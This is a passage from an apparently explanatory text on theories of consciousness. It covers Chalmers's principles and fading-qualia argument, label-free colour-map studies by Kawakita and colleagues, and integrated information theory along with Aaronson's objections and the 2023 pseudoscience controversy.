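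### Adding experience to the basic list

Chalmers takes the history of electromagnetism as his model. Many nineteenth-century physicists hoped to explain electricity and magnetism by the motions of a hidden mechanical medium. James Clerk Maxwell at first pictured space as full of tiny spinning cells with small wheels between them. Physicists eventually gave up looking for such machinery, accepted electric charge and electromagnetic fields as basic features of the world, and wrote down the laws that govern them. Nobody explains charge in terms of anything simpler, but the laws explain why a current deflects a compass needle and what light is.

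Chalmers thinks experience should be treated as basic, like mass, charge and spacetime. New laws would link physical processes to the experiences, if any, that accompany them. These laws would leave physics as it is, since he accepts that physical events already have physical causes. He calls this view *naturalistic dualism*. It is dualist because experience is not among the properties physicists deal with, and naturalistic because the world still consists of a few basic things that obey simple laws. He therefore expects a theory of consciousness to look more like physics than like biology, which is full of complicated detail.

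In his 1997 reply to critics, Chalmers wrote that a finished theory would let us take the physical facts about a system, apply the laws, and derive exactly what the system experiences. He admitted that no theory yet allowed this, and that nobody even had a precise notation for describing experiences. He also thought that people who take the link between the physical facts and experience to be an identity rather than a law would discover it and use it in the same way.

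The comparison with charge has a weakness. Physicists accepted charge because bodies moved in ways that mechanics couldn't explain, but on Chalmers's view, physics already explains every movement a person makes, including the mouth movements involved in saying "that hurts". He replies that experience is itself one of the facts to be explained, not something postulated to explain other facts. This reply is fair if one agrees that experience is such a fact. But it means that the history of charge can show only that a theory with new basic laws is respectable, not that consciousness needs one.

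### Three principles

Chalmers's first principle, *structural coherence*, is that the structure of experience matches the structure of awareness. He defines awareness by its function, so a person is aware of information when it is directly available for controlling what they do and say. For example, the colours we experience vary in three ways, in hue, saturation and brightness, and the visual system analyses light along three axes. Similarly, a more intense emotion has a greater effect on what the brain does next.

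The principle would let neuroscientists explain some features of experience indirectly. They could use ordinary methods to explain why the brain sorts colours along three axes, and the principle would then explain why colour experience has three dimensions too. They might even learn something about the structure of a bat's experience in the same way. But Chalmers says the principle can't explain everything about experience. We can make sense of someone whose experiences of red and green are swapped compared with ours while all the similarities and differences between colours stay the same, so there is more to seeing red than its place in a structure.

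The second principle, *organizational invariance*, is that two systems with the same functional organization, at a fine enough level of detail, have the same experiences. A system's functional organization consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's state depends on the other parts and on inputs from outside. If a silicon chip did the job of each neuron in someone's brain, the resulting system would experience what that person does. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle leaves open whether the laws of nature allow only neurons and similar cells to have the right organization. It also doesn't rule out imaginary worlds where a silicon duplicate has no experience.

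Chalmers counts neither principle as basic, because awareness and organization are features of complicated systems. His candidate for a basic law is the *double-aspect* principle, which suggests that information, or at least some of it, has both a physical and an experiential aspect. Information in his sense exists wherever something can be in one of several states and the differences between the states have effects. A thermostat that can switch the heating on or off carries a very small amount. The double-aspect principle might explain the other two. The same structure would appear in the brain and in experience because both would be aspects of the same information, and a silicon duplicate would keep the experience because it kept the information. Chalmers called the idea extremely speculative in 1995, and two years later he wrote that it was probably wrong.

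### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defends the second principle with a thought experiment. ("Qualia" are the qualities of experience, such as the look of red.) He supposes that the principle is false and that Robot, a silicon duplicate of his brain, would experience nothing.

He then imagines a series of systems between himself and Robot. In the first, a chip replaces a single neuron. It receives the same electrical and chemical signals, computes the neuron's response, and sends it on. In the second, chips replace two neighbouring neurons and signal to each other directly. In later systems, chips replace larger and larger groups of neurons until only chips are left. Since each replacement does the old part's job, every system in the series behaves just as Chalmers would.

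Suppose he is at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms, while Robot, in the same seat, experiences nothing. Then experience must either stop suddenly somewhere along the series between them or fade gradually.

If experience stops suddenly as neurons are replaced one by one, then replacing one neuron removes a whole field of experience, and someone could switch that experience on and off by swapping the original neuron in and out. Chalmers points out that no known basic law has jumps like this.

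If it fades, there is a system about halfway along, which Chalmers calls Joe, that still has experiences, but feeble ones. Joe sees pale pink where Chalmers sees bright red, and his headache is only a twinge. But Joe's brain works just as Chalmers's does, so Joe says that the red is vivid and his head is throbbing. He also believes it, at least if judging is a matter of how the brain works. Joe is rational and attentive, and nothing in his brain is malfunctioning, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that Joe's experiences never faded, in which case Robot is conscious.

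John Searle, a philosopher who thinks that consciousness depends on the brain's biology, imagined a different ending, in which the patient realises that he is going blind and tries to say so, but hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers replies that realising something is a change in the mind, and that nothing has changed in how this brain works that could be the realisation.

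Some real patients are badly wrong about their own experience, such as people with *blindness denial*, who insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that these patients, unlike Joe, have damaged reasoning. But a sceptic who doubts that Robot has experiences already thinks that a system can sincerely report experiences without having any. Joe's reports come from the same organization as Robot's, so it is unclear why the sceptic should trust Joe's more.

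Mogensen resists the argument by assuming that consciousness has vague boundaries and that the brain activity behind it forms a whole that doesn't divide neatly into parts. If so, the systems in the middle of the series need not be definitely conscious and mistaken. There may be no fact about whether they are conscious, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

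The fading argument is about whether Robot has any experience. Chalmers uses a second argument to address whether Robot's red is like ours. Suppose that he sees red and his silicon duplicate sees blue. If the change from neurons to chips happens in ten equal stages, at least one stage must make a difference big enough to notice, because ten unnoticeable steps can't lead from red to blue. Now suppose that his head contains the chips for that stage as a backup circuit, with a switch. Each flip of the switch changes how the apple on his desk looks to him, but he never notices, because his brain's organization stays the same. Chalmers adds that if such *dancing qualia* were possible, they might be happening to all of us now, since the molecules in our neurons change constantly.

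Chalmers expects that if surgeons ever carry out such replacements, the patients will say that nothing has changed, and hardly anyone will still doubt the principle of organizational invariance. But the patients would say this even if their experiences had faded, so their reports can't count as evidence for the principle. The case for it therefore depends on how confident we are that a rational, attentive subject can't be badly wrong about their own experience, and on whether that confidence should extend to brains unlike any we have encountered.

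### Making a map of colours

Structural coherence is easier to study. Someone who knows only the distances between pairs of cities can draw a map, though it may come out rotated or mirror-reversed. Researchers can do the same with colours by asking people how different each pair looks and treating the answers as distances. A computer then places the colours as points whose distances match the ratings as closely as possible. Red ends up near orange and far from green.

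Researchers usually compare two people's maps by pairing the points for the same physical colour, so my point for a ripe tomato goes with yours. This assumes that our experiences of tomatoes match, which is what is in doubt. Genji Kawakita, Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Masafumi Oizumi and their colleagues use a method that ignores which colour each point stands for and compares only the distances within each map.

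Suppose, for example, that my map has three colours, with red 2 units from orange and 5 from blue, and orange 6 from blue. Your map has three unlabelled points. X and Y are 5 apart, Y and Z are 2 apart, and X and Z are 6 apart. Only Y and Z are close enough to be red and orange, so X is blue. Y is 5 from X, as red is from blue, so Y is red and Z is orange. But if red and orange had both been 5 from blue, we could have swapped them without changing any distance, so the method couldn't have told them apart.

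With more colours and imperfect ratings, the computer looks for the pairing with the smallest total mismatch. If it pairs my colours i and j with your points k and l, the mismatch for that pair is

(Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)²,

where D is the distance in my map and D′ the distance in yours. Three colours can be paired with three points in 6 ways, but 93 colours allow about 10¹⁴⁴, far too many to try. The program instead starts from many different guesses, improves each one step by step, and keeps the best. It may also divide a colour's match among several points.

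### What Kawakita and colleagues found

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, collected ratings online for 93 colours. Participants saw two coloured discs for a quarter of a second, then rated how different they looked on an eight-point scale. The researchers recruited 488 people from the general population and kept 426, mainly excluding inattentive or inconsistent participants. They also recruited 548 people who described themselves as colour-blind and tested them with images of numbers made of coloured dots. They excluded anyone who read too many of the numbers that colour-blind people usually miss, or too few of those they can see. That left 257 people, most of whom probably had some form of red-green colour blindness.

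There are 4,371 pairs of 93 colours, counting each colour paired with itself, and no participant rated more than 162 of them. The researchers therefore pooled ratings to make one map for each group of 128 people, so that about five people rated each pair. They compared 20 random pairs of groups of each kind. The table gives the average percentage of colours that the program matched correctly without labels.

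| Groups compared | Same colour was the best match | Among the best three | Among the best five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two groups with typical colour vision | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Two colour-blind groups | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| One group of each kind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The program matched about 47 of 93 colours exactly between two groups with typical vision, and most of its misses were close. Between typical and colour-blind groups, it matched only three or four. Reds and greens lay close together in the colour-blind groups' maps, as expected for people who have trouble telling them apart.

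The maps of the two kinds of group had a fair amount in common, even though the matching between them failed. In one example, the distances in the two maps had a correlation of 0.66 when the researchers used the labels. They think the difference over reds and greens was enough to make the matching fail. The colour-blind participants also saw the discs in different positions and used a differently numbered scale. This makes the comparison a little less clean, though it is hard to see how it would bring red and green closer together in their maps.

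A group's map can hide differences between its members. In 2015 some people saw a dress in a photograph as blue and black, and others saw it as white and gold. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Do We See the Same Colors as Others?*, the neuroscientist Andreas Bartels attributes this to differences in how people's brains allow for the lighting. If one person in a hundred had an unusual map, pooling the group's ratings would hide it. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that they would need more than 4,000 ratings from one person to make a reliable map for that person. According to a University of Tokyo press release, studies of individuals will follow.

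Some of the same researchers worked with Yusuke Moriguchi to compare children's colour maps with adults', as Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes. They found that the children's maps broadly resembled the adults', with some changes as children grew. In reply, Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, added random errors to the adults' ratings, with more errors for younger ages, and reproduced the apparent changes. On a scale from 1 to 4, a child who means 1 can only err upwards, so careless answers raise the average.

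Their more general objection is that such ratings can't isolate experience. Scientists can model colour-similarity ratings well using basic signals from early in the visual system, so a difference between two groups' maps might arise anywhere from the cells of the eye onwards. Structural coherence predicts some of this, because it holds that the structure of experience mirrors the brain's processing. But the ratings are reports, and so belong to what Chalmers calls awareness. They can show that awareness has the structure we would expect from the visual system, but we have to assume the principle to conclude anything about experience from them, so they can't test it. Kawakita and colleagues accept part of this, and call their maps approximations that may also reflect concepts and other kinds of thinking.

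### Finding the map in the brain

In 2009 Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger scanned people's brains while they looked at different colours. They could tell which colour someone was seeing most accurately from V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. But in two later areas, V4 and VO1, colours that looked more alike produced more similar patterns of activity, which wasn't the case in V1.

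Bartels and his colleague Michael Bannert asked whether colours produce similar activity in different people's brains. According to Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains*, they scanned 15 people looking at shades of red, green and yellow, and used the results to predict from someone's brain activity which colour that person was seeing. Bartels told the magazine that such findings can't show how it feels to see red.

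*Principal bundle geometry of qualia* (2026) proposes a further use for label-free matching. Its theory divides the structure of experience into a part that should be common to everyone and a part that each person learns. Researchers would first check whether the common part matches between individuals, then measure how closely the learned part does. A mismatch at the first stage would count against the theory's main assumption.

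### What a matching map leaves open

Matching maps rule out some differences in colour experience. Suppose tomatoes looked to you the way grass looks to me, and grass the way tomatoes look to me, with the rest of your colours unchanged. If we judged similarity in the same way, you would rate tomatoes as closer in colour to limes than to oranges, and Kawakita and colleagues' program would pair your tomato with my grass. It found no such swap between groups of people with typical colour vision.

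Comparing maps of colour similarity would miss a more thorough difference. The philosopher Keith Allen points out in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that if we see red differently and our experiences still have the same structure, we must see every other colour differently too. Your colours might be shifted as a whole, or be unlike any I have seen, and still have the same similarities to one another. Kawakita and colleagues agree that a matching map is necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences.

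A matching map also doesn't show that there is any experience. In an earlier paper, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, four of the researchers obtained a colour map from the language model GPT-4. The matching program could match it with the map of people who have typical colour vision, but not with the map of colour-blind people. Kawakita and colleagues don't conclude that language models see colours. People have written a lot about which colours look alike, and a system that learned from this writing could reproduce the pattern without seeing anything.

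If organizational invariance is true, exact functional duplicates must have the same experiences. But two people are not functional duplicates, and neither are a person and a language model, so we can't use the principle to determine whether your red is like mine. Someone who believes that experience is nothing but structure can reply that there is no further fact to determine. Chalmers disagrees, and the dispute depends on whether the idea of reversed colours makes sense, which no set of ratings can decide.

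### Laws without a reason, and laws for brains alone

The philosopher Eugene Mills objected that Chalmers's laws would not solve the hard problem, because at best they would be a sophisticated list of correlations between brain states and experiences. He compared explaining experience with such laws to explaining why a sheep is black by saying that it belongs to the class of black things. Chalmers replied that the sheep explanation is as complicated as the fact it explains, while a good law is far simpler than the facts that follow from it. A short law from which we could derive a whole table of brain states and their corresponding experiences would explain a lot, as Newton's laws did, even though the table alone would explain very little.

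He also thought Mills had defined the problem so that nobody could solve it. If the only acceptable solution is a derivation from physics, and there isn't one, the problem is an "impossible problem" and not a hard one. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on having the short law. None of the three principles would yet let anyone derive even a simple experience, such as the taste of salt, from a description of a brain.

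The philosopher William Seager had a doubt much like Levine's. He found it odd that nature should have laws about complex organizations. Chalmers agrees that a basic law about brains would be as strange as one about telephones, so he wants organizational invariance to follow from a law about something simple, such as information.

But information is everywhere, so the law seems to imply that thermostats have experience. Chalmers suggests that a thermostat might have an extremely simple experience, and that it would be surprising if a basic property appeared only now and then. The alternative is that only some information comes with experience. But if we define that information as what is available for controlling a whole organism, we are back to a law about complicated systems. Chalmers also mentions that several simple laws might together imply that experience arises only in complex cases,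 but he gives no example.

Chalmers's laws also seem to leave experience with no effect on what people do. He finds no fatal flaw in that, but would rather avoid it. He is drawn to Bertrand Russell's idea that physics describes what things do, not what they are in themselves. For example, physics describes mass as resistance to acceleration. Perhaps what has the mass is itself experience, or some simpler ingredient of experience, in which case experience would help cause what people do.

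If the basic ingredients of the world each have a little experience, we still have to explain how billions of these small experiences in a brain make up one person's experience of a basketball game. Seager called this the *combination problem*, and Chalmers considered it the hardest problem for such views. It also looks rather like the original problem, since we would again have a description of the parts and no way to see why they add up to this experience.

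## Integrated information theory: a theory precise enough to be refuted

Chalmers wanted a short law from which anyone could work out what a system experiences, but he didn't have one. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has been developing something similar since 2004, called integrated information theory (IIT). It includes a procedure that starts from a description of how a system's parts affect one another and is supposed to determine whether the system is conscious, how conscious it is and what its experience is like. Tononi thinks this works because an experience is identical to a certain physical structure, rather than linked to one by a law, as Chalmers proposed.

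Few theories of consciousness are definite enough for outsiders to calculate what they imply. In 2014 a computer scientist calculated that, according to IIT, some very simple machines would be more conscious than people. He thought this refuted the theory. Tononi accepted the result but continued to defend the theory.

### Starting from experience

Tononi starts with experience, asks what is true of every possible experience, and then asks what a physical system would have to be like to account for that. Most theorists start with the brain and ask how it could produce experience. In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) describe Tononi's approach as tackling the hard problem backwards.

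Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues set out the current version of the theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), published in a journal in 2023. They begin with the claim that experience exists, which nobody can doubt without having the experience of doubting. They then add five features that they think every conceivable experience has. They call these six claims *axioms* and pair each with a *postulate*, a requirement that a conscious physical system must meet. Their example of an experience is waking from dreamless sleep and seeing a white bedroom wall.

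| | Axiom: the experience | Postulate: the physical system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existence | There is an experience | Its parts can affect things and be affected |
| Intrinsicality | It exists for itself | Its parts affect one another |
| Information | It is this particular experience, of a white wall | Its present state picks out one particular past state and one future state |
| Integration | It is one experience, and the left side of the room is not a separate one | Cutting it into parts weakens the link between its present state and the states it picks out |
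| Exclusion | It has limits, and leaves out the wall behind the person's head | It has a definite set of parts, the set that holds together most strongly |
| Composition | It has structure, with the body on the bed and the bed in the room | Smaller groups of its parts also pick out states, and these overlap |

A feature counts as an axiom only if nobody can conceive of an experience without it. Albantakis and colleagues considered space, the flow of time, mood and a sense of self, among others, and rejected them all because we can conceive of experiences that lack them. People report having had such experiences in dreams, while meditating and on drugs. Barrett and colleagues think that five of the six axioms are obvious from introspection, but that the sixth, exclusion, is only a reasonable assumption.

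The step from axioms to postulates is less secure. Albantakis and colleagues call it an inference to a good explanation and don't claim it is a deduction. They propose that an experience is identical to the *cause–effect structure* of a system that meets the postulates. This structure consists of everything the system's parts, singly and in groups, specify about one another's past and future. Every feature of the experience should correspond to a feature of this structure, "with no additional ingredients".

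### Phi for two units

IIT has two measures with nearly the same name. Small phi (φ) measures how much would be lost if someone cut a system into parts. Big phi (Φ) measures how much consciousness there is. In outline, the calculation goes like this:

1. List the states that each unit can be in, and the probability of each next state given every present state.
2. For each group of units, find the past state and the future state that its present state picks out most strongly.
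3. Replace some of the connections within the group with random noise, choosing the cut that makes the least difference for its size. The loss is the group's φ.
4. Where groups overlap, keep only the one with the highest φ. That group is conscious, and the others are not.
5. Within that group, find each smaller set of units that picks out past and future states of units in the group. These are *distinctions*. Then find the overlaps among them, which are *relations*. Each has a φ of its own, and their sum is Φ.

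To measure a loss, let p be the probability of the state in question with all connections intact, and q its probability once noise has replaced some of them. For a future state, the loss is

φ = p × log₂(p/q).

The formula for a past state is similar, and φ is the smaller of the two losses.

*Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (McQueen, Durham and Müller, 2023) applies this to two units, A and B, that swap states at every step. Suppose A is on and B is off. B is about to take A's state, so it will certainly be on, and p = 1. If noise replaced the connection from A to B, B would be as likely to be off as on, so q = ½. The loss is 1 × log₂ 2 = 1. A is on because B was on one step earlier, and the loss there is also 1. So A's distinction is that B was on and will be on, and its φ is 1. Similarly, B's distinction is that A was off and will be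 off, and its φ is 1.

The past and future halves of A's distinction concern the same unit in the same state, which IIT counts as a relation. Its φ is also 1, and so is that of the matching relation for B. Adding the two distinctions and the two relations gives

Φ = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.

McQueen and colleagues skip the steps that decide which group of units is conscious, but those steps are easy here. Cutting either connection loses 1, so the pair's φ is above zero. Unit A has a φ of zero on its own because its next state depends only on B. The theory therefore counts the pair as conscious, but neither unit by itself.

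The pair has the same Φ and the same structure in all four of its possible states, including the one in which both units are off. In IIT, Φ and the structure depend on what the units would do to each other, not just on what they are doing. Suppose both units are off, and a unit without input stays off. Cutting the wires between them then leaves their activity unchanged, but Φ falls from 4 to 0.

Albantakis and colleagues give an example with three units, a, B and C, which influence one another only with some probability, so the φ values are smaller. The φ of a alone is 0.06, that of all three units is 0.13, and that of a and B is 0.17. According to the theory, a and B are therefore conscious as a pair and C is left out, even though the three together also form a connected whole.

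This rule gives IIT an answer to the combination problem. The parts of a conscious system have no experiences of their own while they belong to it, so there are no small experiences to add up. But the answer depends on the axiom that Barrett and colleagues find least obvious. Oddly, the rule also implies that if the connections to C grew strong enough for the trio to have the highest φ, the pair's experience would end and the trio's would begin, even if nothing inside the pair had changed.

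### Why nobody has calculated phi for a brain

The calculations grow very fast with the number of units. McQueen and colleagues mention a published three-unit system with 60 relations and a five-unit system with more than 13,000. A human brain has tens of billions of neurons.

Barrett and colleagues argue that computing power is not the only obstacle. IIT requires the probability of each next state given only the present state, but a brain's next state also depends on its past states. A neuron that has just fired needs a moment before it can fire again, so whether a silent neuron can fire next depends on how recently it fired. A description of only which neurons are firing now therefore gives no single probability for what happens next, which leaves the formula without a definite input. The theory also requires us to try every way of dividing the system into units, from brain regions down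 to atoms, and every length of time step, and to keep whichever gives the highest value. Nobody has worked out how to do this. Barrett and colleagues conclude that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems and that nobody has computed it for one.

Researchers have tested IIT with substitutes for Φ, its measure of integrated information. One of these, the *perturbational complexity index* (PCI), is used in a technique that IIT helped to inspire for judging whether unresponsive patients are conscious. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into someone's head and record the brain's electrical response. The response is varied and spreads widely in people who are awake, but it is uniform and stays near the site of the pulse in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. The PCI measures this difference.

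IIT predicted this result, but Barrett and colleagues object to calling such measures approximations to Φ. An engineer can use Newton's law to approximate a rocket's path because we can calculate how far the result could be from Einstein's. Nobody can calculate how far PCI is from Φ, so using it is more like judging a country's standard of living by its GDP. Barrett and colleagues also point out that PCI results fit weaker versions of IIT equally well, and arguably global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) too.

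### Aaronson's machines

The objection that made IIT notorious requires no brain measurements. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson looked for simple systems whose parts depend heavily on one another, such as one based on the codes that protect data on DVDs.

The formula 3 + 2x uses two numbers, 3 and 2. It gives 5 when x is 1 and 7 when x is 2, and changing either number changes both results. A machine can do the same with a long list of numbers, so that every result depends on every number. However the machine is divided in two, each half depends on the other about as much as it possibly could. Aaronson calculated that, under the definition of Φ he was using, such a machine can have a Φ equal to half of all the information it contains. With about 10¹⁴ numbers, its Φ would exceed any plausible value for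 a human brain. He argued that networks of ordinary logic gates, each connected to only a few others, could also have a very large Φ.

The machine only does arithmetic, and Aaronson could not believe it was conscious at all, let alone more conscious than a person. He granted that a high Φ might be necessary for consciousness but denied that it could be sufficient.

He also noticed that the definition was fragile. Every way of dividing his first machine scored the same, so the rules gave no single value for Φ. To get one, he had to alter the machine so that, intuitively, it integrated only half as much information. IIT 4.0 has a rule for breaking such ties.

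Tononi replied with a 14-page essay, which Aaronson quotes at length in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi agreed that such networks would be conscious, and added that even a simple flat, square grid of logic gates, each linked to its neighbours, would be conscious. Aaronson estimates that the Φ of a grid grows with the square root of the number of gates. A grid would therefore have to be much larger than Aaronson's networks to match a brain's Φ, but nothing in the theory limits its size. According to Barrett and colleagues, Φ grows without limit even if every gate in the grid is inactive.

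Tononi argued for accepting this on the grounds that a theory should be judged by evidence, not intuition, since people once thought it common sense that the Sun went round the Earth. As evidence, he pointed to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cerebral cortex. People who lose their cerebellum remain conscious, but people who lose their cortex do not. IIT can explain this difference because the cerebellum's modules have few connections with one another.

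Aaronson thought Tononi was applying a double standard. If we can't rely on common sense to judge that a grid is unconscious, we can't rely on it for the cerebellum either. Perhaps the cerebellum has its own experience, which the rest of the brain has no access to. Tononi claimed only that *our* consciousness doesn't depend on the cerebellum. That finding shows which parts of the brain matter to the person who reports, but it doesn't show that a system with low Φ has no experience.

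Aaronson defended the use of common sense with an analogy. If a new thermometer showed that boiling water is colder than ice, we would throw the thermometer away, because part of what we mean by "hot" is whatever boiling water has more of than ice. Similarly, he thinks, part of what we mean by "conscious" is something that people have and DVD players lack.

Adam McKenty, a reader of Aaronson's blog, gave a good reply. We can feel heat in many things, but each of us can observe consciousness in only one thing, ourselves. If people could feel heat only in an electric kettle, they would notice that it gets hot only when plugged in and switched on. They might then think it obvious that a frying pan, which has no plug or switch, could never be hot. Aaronson agreed, and said that his test was really about observable signs of consciousness, such as intelligence. That makes the test easier to apply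 but weakens the refutation, since IIT is not a theory of intelligence.

Tononi also tried to make the idea of a conscious grid seem less strange. When we look at a blank wall, he wrote, we experience a great deal of structure, because each point is to the left or right of others and near them or far away. Something in the brain must account for that structure, and he thinks a grid of connected units does. Aaronson answered that seeing a wall feels like something, but that doesn't mean being a wall does. He seems to have missed part of the argument, since Tononi's claim concerns grids like those in the visual areas of the brain. But the claim that a grid on its own has an experience is much stronger than the claim that such a grid gives a person's experience its spatial layout.

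Barrett and colleagues try to soften the result. An inactive grid never changes, so its experience would be of unchanging empty space, without objects, thoughts or even a sense of time. They conclude that such a grid would have only a minimal kind of consciousness, however high its Φ. This is a reasonable description of the grid's experience if IIT is true. But Albantakis and colleagues define Φ as the quantity of consciousness, so this defence of the theory gives up one of its definitions. Barrett and colleagues also admit that even a little consciousness in a grid may seem a problem.

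Aaronson ended his first essay by praising IIT for being "demonstrably wrong". He wrote that this puts it in about the top 2% of mathematical theories of consciousness, because nearly all the others are so vague that they "can only aspire to wrongness". McQueen and colleagues also value IIT's precision. They don't assume that the theory is true, but it is explicit enough that they can use it to examine the idea that consciousness affects quantum measurements.

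Aaronson demonstrated that IIT implies the machine is conscious. "Demonstrably" is too strong a word for his claim that the theory is wrong, because that also requires the premise that the machine isn't conscious, which Tononi denies. But most people who read about the machine can still believe IIT only by accepting something they would otherwise have thought absurd.

### Lamarck's four conditions

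IIT does well on the first two conditions for a well-formed explanation. Its target is experience, along with the features that every experience has, and its proponents don't substitute attention or report for it. They also specify what is responsible for experience more exactly than Lamarck specified his mechanism, since they can calculate a value for a system as simple as a pair of switches and he never gave a rate at which stretching lengthens a neck.

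The third condition is that the process would produce the target if it were real, as Lamarck's would produce long necks. IIT comes closest to meeting it in its account of the experience of space. Take four units in a square, each connected to the units beside it but not to the one diagonally opposite. Of the 15 ways to choose one or more units, 13 give a connected group, which can't be divided without cutting a connection. The other two are the diagonal pairs, which contribute nothing as pairs. In a larger grid, the connected groups overlap and contain one another just as patches of the visual field do. Barrett and colleagues report similar work that links one-way chains of units to the feeling that time passes. They consider these accounts an achievement no other major theory can match.

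These are partial derivations of the kind Muehlhauser asked for, since a detail of the theory corresponds to a detail of experience. But they assume that there is an experience and explain only its layout. Researchers are still working on colour, and the theory does not yet explain why ripe tomatoes look red rather than green.

IIT asserts that there is an experience at all, but doesn't derive it. The gap is easiest to see in the axiom of intrinsicality, which is that an experience exists *for itself*, meaning there is something it is like to have it. The matching postulate is that the system has effects *on itself*. The wording is similar, but the two units that swap states clearly affect each other, and it is still an open question whether there is anything it is like to be them.

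The argument that the postulates are sufficient also has a gap. Albantakis and colleagues reason that no other feature is essential to experience, so a system needs no other physical property to be conscious. But even if they have found every feature that all experiences share, it doesn't follow that every system with the physical counterparts of those features is conscious. Similarly, every book has a beginning, an end and an order, but a queue has all three and isn't a book.

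Aaronson makes the point by imagining a being whose Φ is a trillion times ours and which experiences nothing. Albantakis and colleagues can answer that the identity doesn't link two separate things, so there is no separate experience to leave out. If the identity is true, that is right, and it may make no sense to ask why it holds. But physicists could justify identifying a gas's temperature with the mean kinetic energy of its molecules, because that energy does everything temperature does. The corresponding argument for IIT is the match between its axioms and postulates, which is much looser. This is why Schurger and Graziano class IIT as a law, and they have a point about the existence of experience.

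IIT meets the third condition for some of the structure of experience but not for its presence. Lamarck's theory also met the condition unevenly, well for necks and badly for antlers. But necks were central to what Lamarck was trying to explain, whereas the part that IIT does not derive is the hard problem.

The fourth condition is that some possible finding would show the theory to be false. Biologists could breed animals for many generations and look at the young, but nobody can look at a grid and see whether it is conscious. In the talk *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, Aaronson (2019) called this the obvious dilemma for any proposal about which physical systems are conscious, since there is no separate "consciousness-meter" to check it against. There has been a public quarrel over whether IIT meets the condition anyway.

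### The charge of pseudoscience

On 16 September 2023, according to Medical Xpress (2023), 124 consciousness scientists and philosophers published an open letter that attacked IIT as pseudoscience. Journalists had been covering an experiment that tested IIT against GNWT, and the signatories thought the coverage gave IIT a standing it hadn't earned. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* quotes a passage in which they list some of the theory's implications: an inactive grid could be more conscious than a human being; human fetuses at very early stages and *organoids*, small clumps of tissue grown in dishes, are probably conscious; and, on some interpretations, even plants may be.

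Others in the field called the letter poorly reasoned and disproportionate. According to The Conversation, the signatories feared that a pseudoscientific theory would discredit consciousness science, while their opponents feared that an unsupported accusation of pseudoscience would.

Liad Mudrik, a neuroscientist who helped to lead the experiment, said in Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* that her team had tested IIT and "managed to falsify one of its predictions". The same article mentions a 2022 review that found 101 empirical studies involving the theory. But the signatories had already argued that such experiments test predictions about brain activity, not the theory's fundamental claims.

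*Nature Neuroscience* published both sides' arguments in 2025. Writing as a group, the critics (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng, 2025) argued in *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* that IIT is unscientific because nobody could test its core claims even in principle. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2025) replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* that the accusation was a symptom of a crisis among the critics. They wrote that the dominant approach assumes consciousness is a matter of the functions or computations a system carries out, and that IIT threatens this approach because it starts from consciousness itself. Zimmer (2025), in the New York Times, quotes their remark that the 2023 letter "had much fervor and little fact". In a third article, *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) examined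 the charge and looked for lessons the field could draw from the clash.

The critics want a theory's central claim to be testable, and they don't think success with less central predictions can make up for one that isn't. Tononi's side wants a theory to start from experience and account for it in objective terms. Albantakis and colleagues treat testable predictions as one virtue of a good explanation among several. An explanation should also cover many facts precisely and in a unified way, be simple, and be consistent with itself and with what we already know. If a theory passes tests in human brains, where people can check it, it may then guide our judgments about infants, other animals and machines.

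The critics' standard is hard to apply evenly. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, a former student of Tononi's, told Scientific American that people could make the same complaint about other theories of consciousness. If GNWT is right that broadcasting makes information conscious, it too has implications for creatures that can't report anything, and nobody can check those either. The critics' two complaints are also in tension. If we know that a grid isn't conscious, then IIT is false, as Aaronson said, and therefore testable. If we don't know, the conscious grid is only a surprising implication and can't count heavily against the theory.

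But IIT has a difficulty that goes beyond grids and plants. In the earlier example, cutting the wires of the two switched-off units changes their Φ but not their activity. The same could happen in a human brain if a surgeon could disable some neurons that were silent anyway. According to IIT, the patient's experience should change, because those neurons could have fired and now can't. But for as long as they would have stayed silent, every other neuron carries on as before, so the patient says exactly what they would have said without the operation. It seems that no experiment that relies on what people say or do at the time could test this part of the theory.

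In a related case, Grasso, Haun and Tononi compare a grid-like brain area with a network that lacks the grid's sideways connections (*Of maps and grids*). Both represent where a stimulus is and direct the eyes to it, but they argue that only the grid can account for the way space feels. Critics have developed this kind of case into a general objection, the unfolding argument.

Barrett, Seth and colleagues suggest separating two theories that share a name. *Strong* IIT is the identity claim, which applies to everything in the universe. *Weak* IIT claims only that measures of integration and information help to explain differences in human consciousness, such as the difference between waking and deep sleep. The PCI results support the weak theory, and doctors can use them without deciding whether a grid has experiences. The critics' charge concerns the strong theory, which Barrett and colleagues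 don't expect to survive in its present form, since its central quantity has no definite value for a brain. They are agnostic about whether anyone can repair it. Anyone who does, they add, will still have to prove that the repaired formula is the only one that fits the axioms.

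## Global workspace against integrated information: what an experiment can settle

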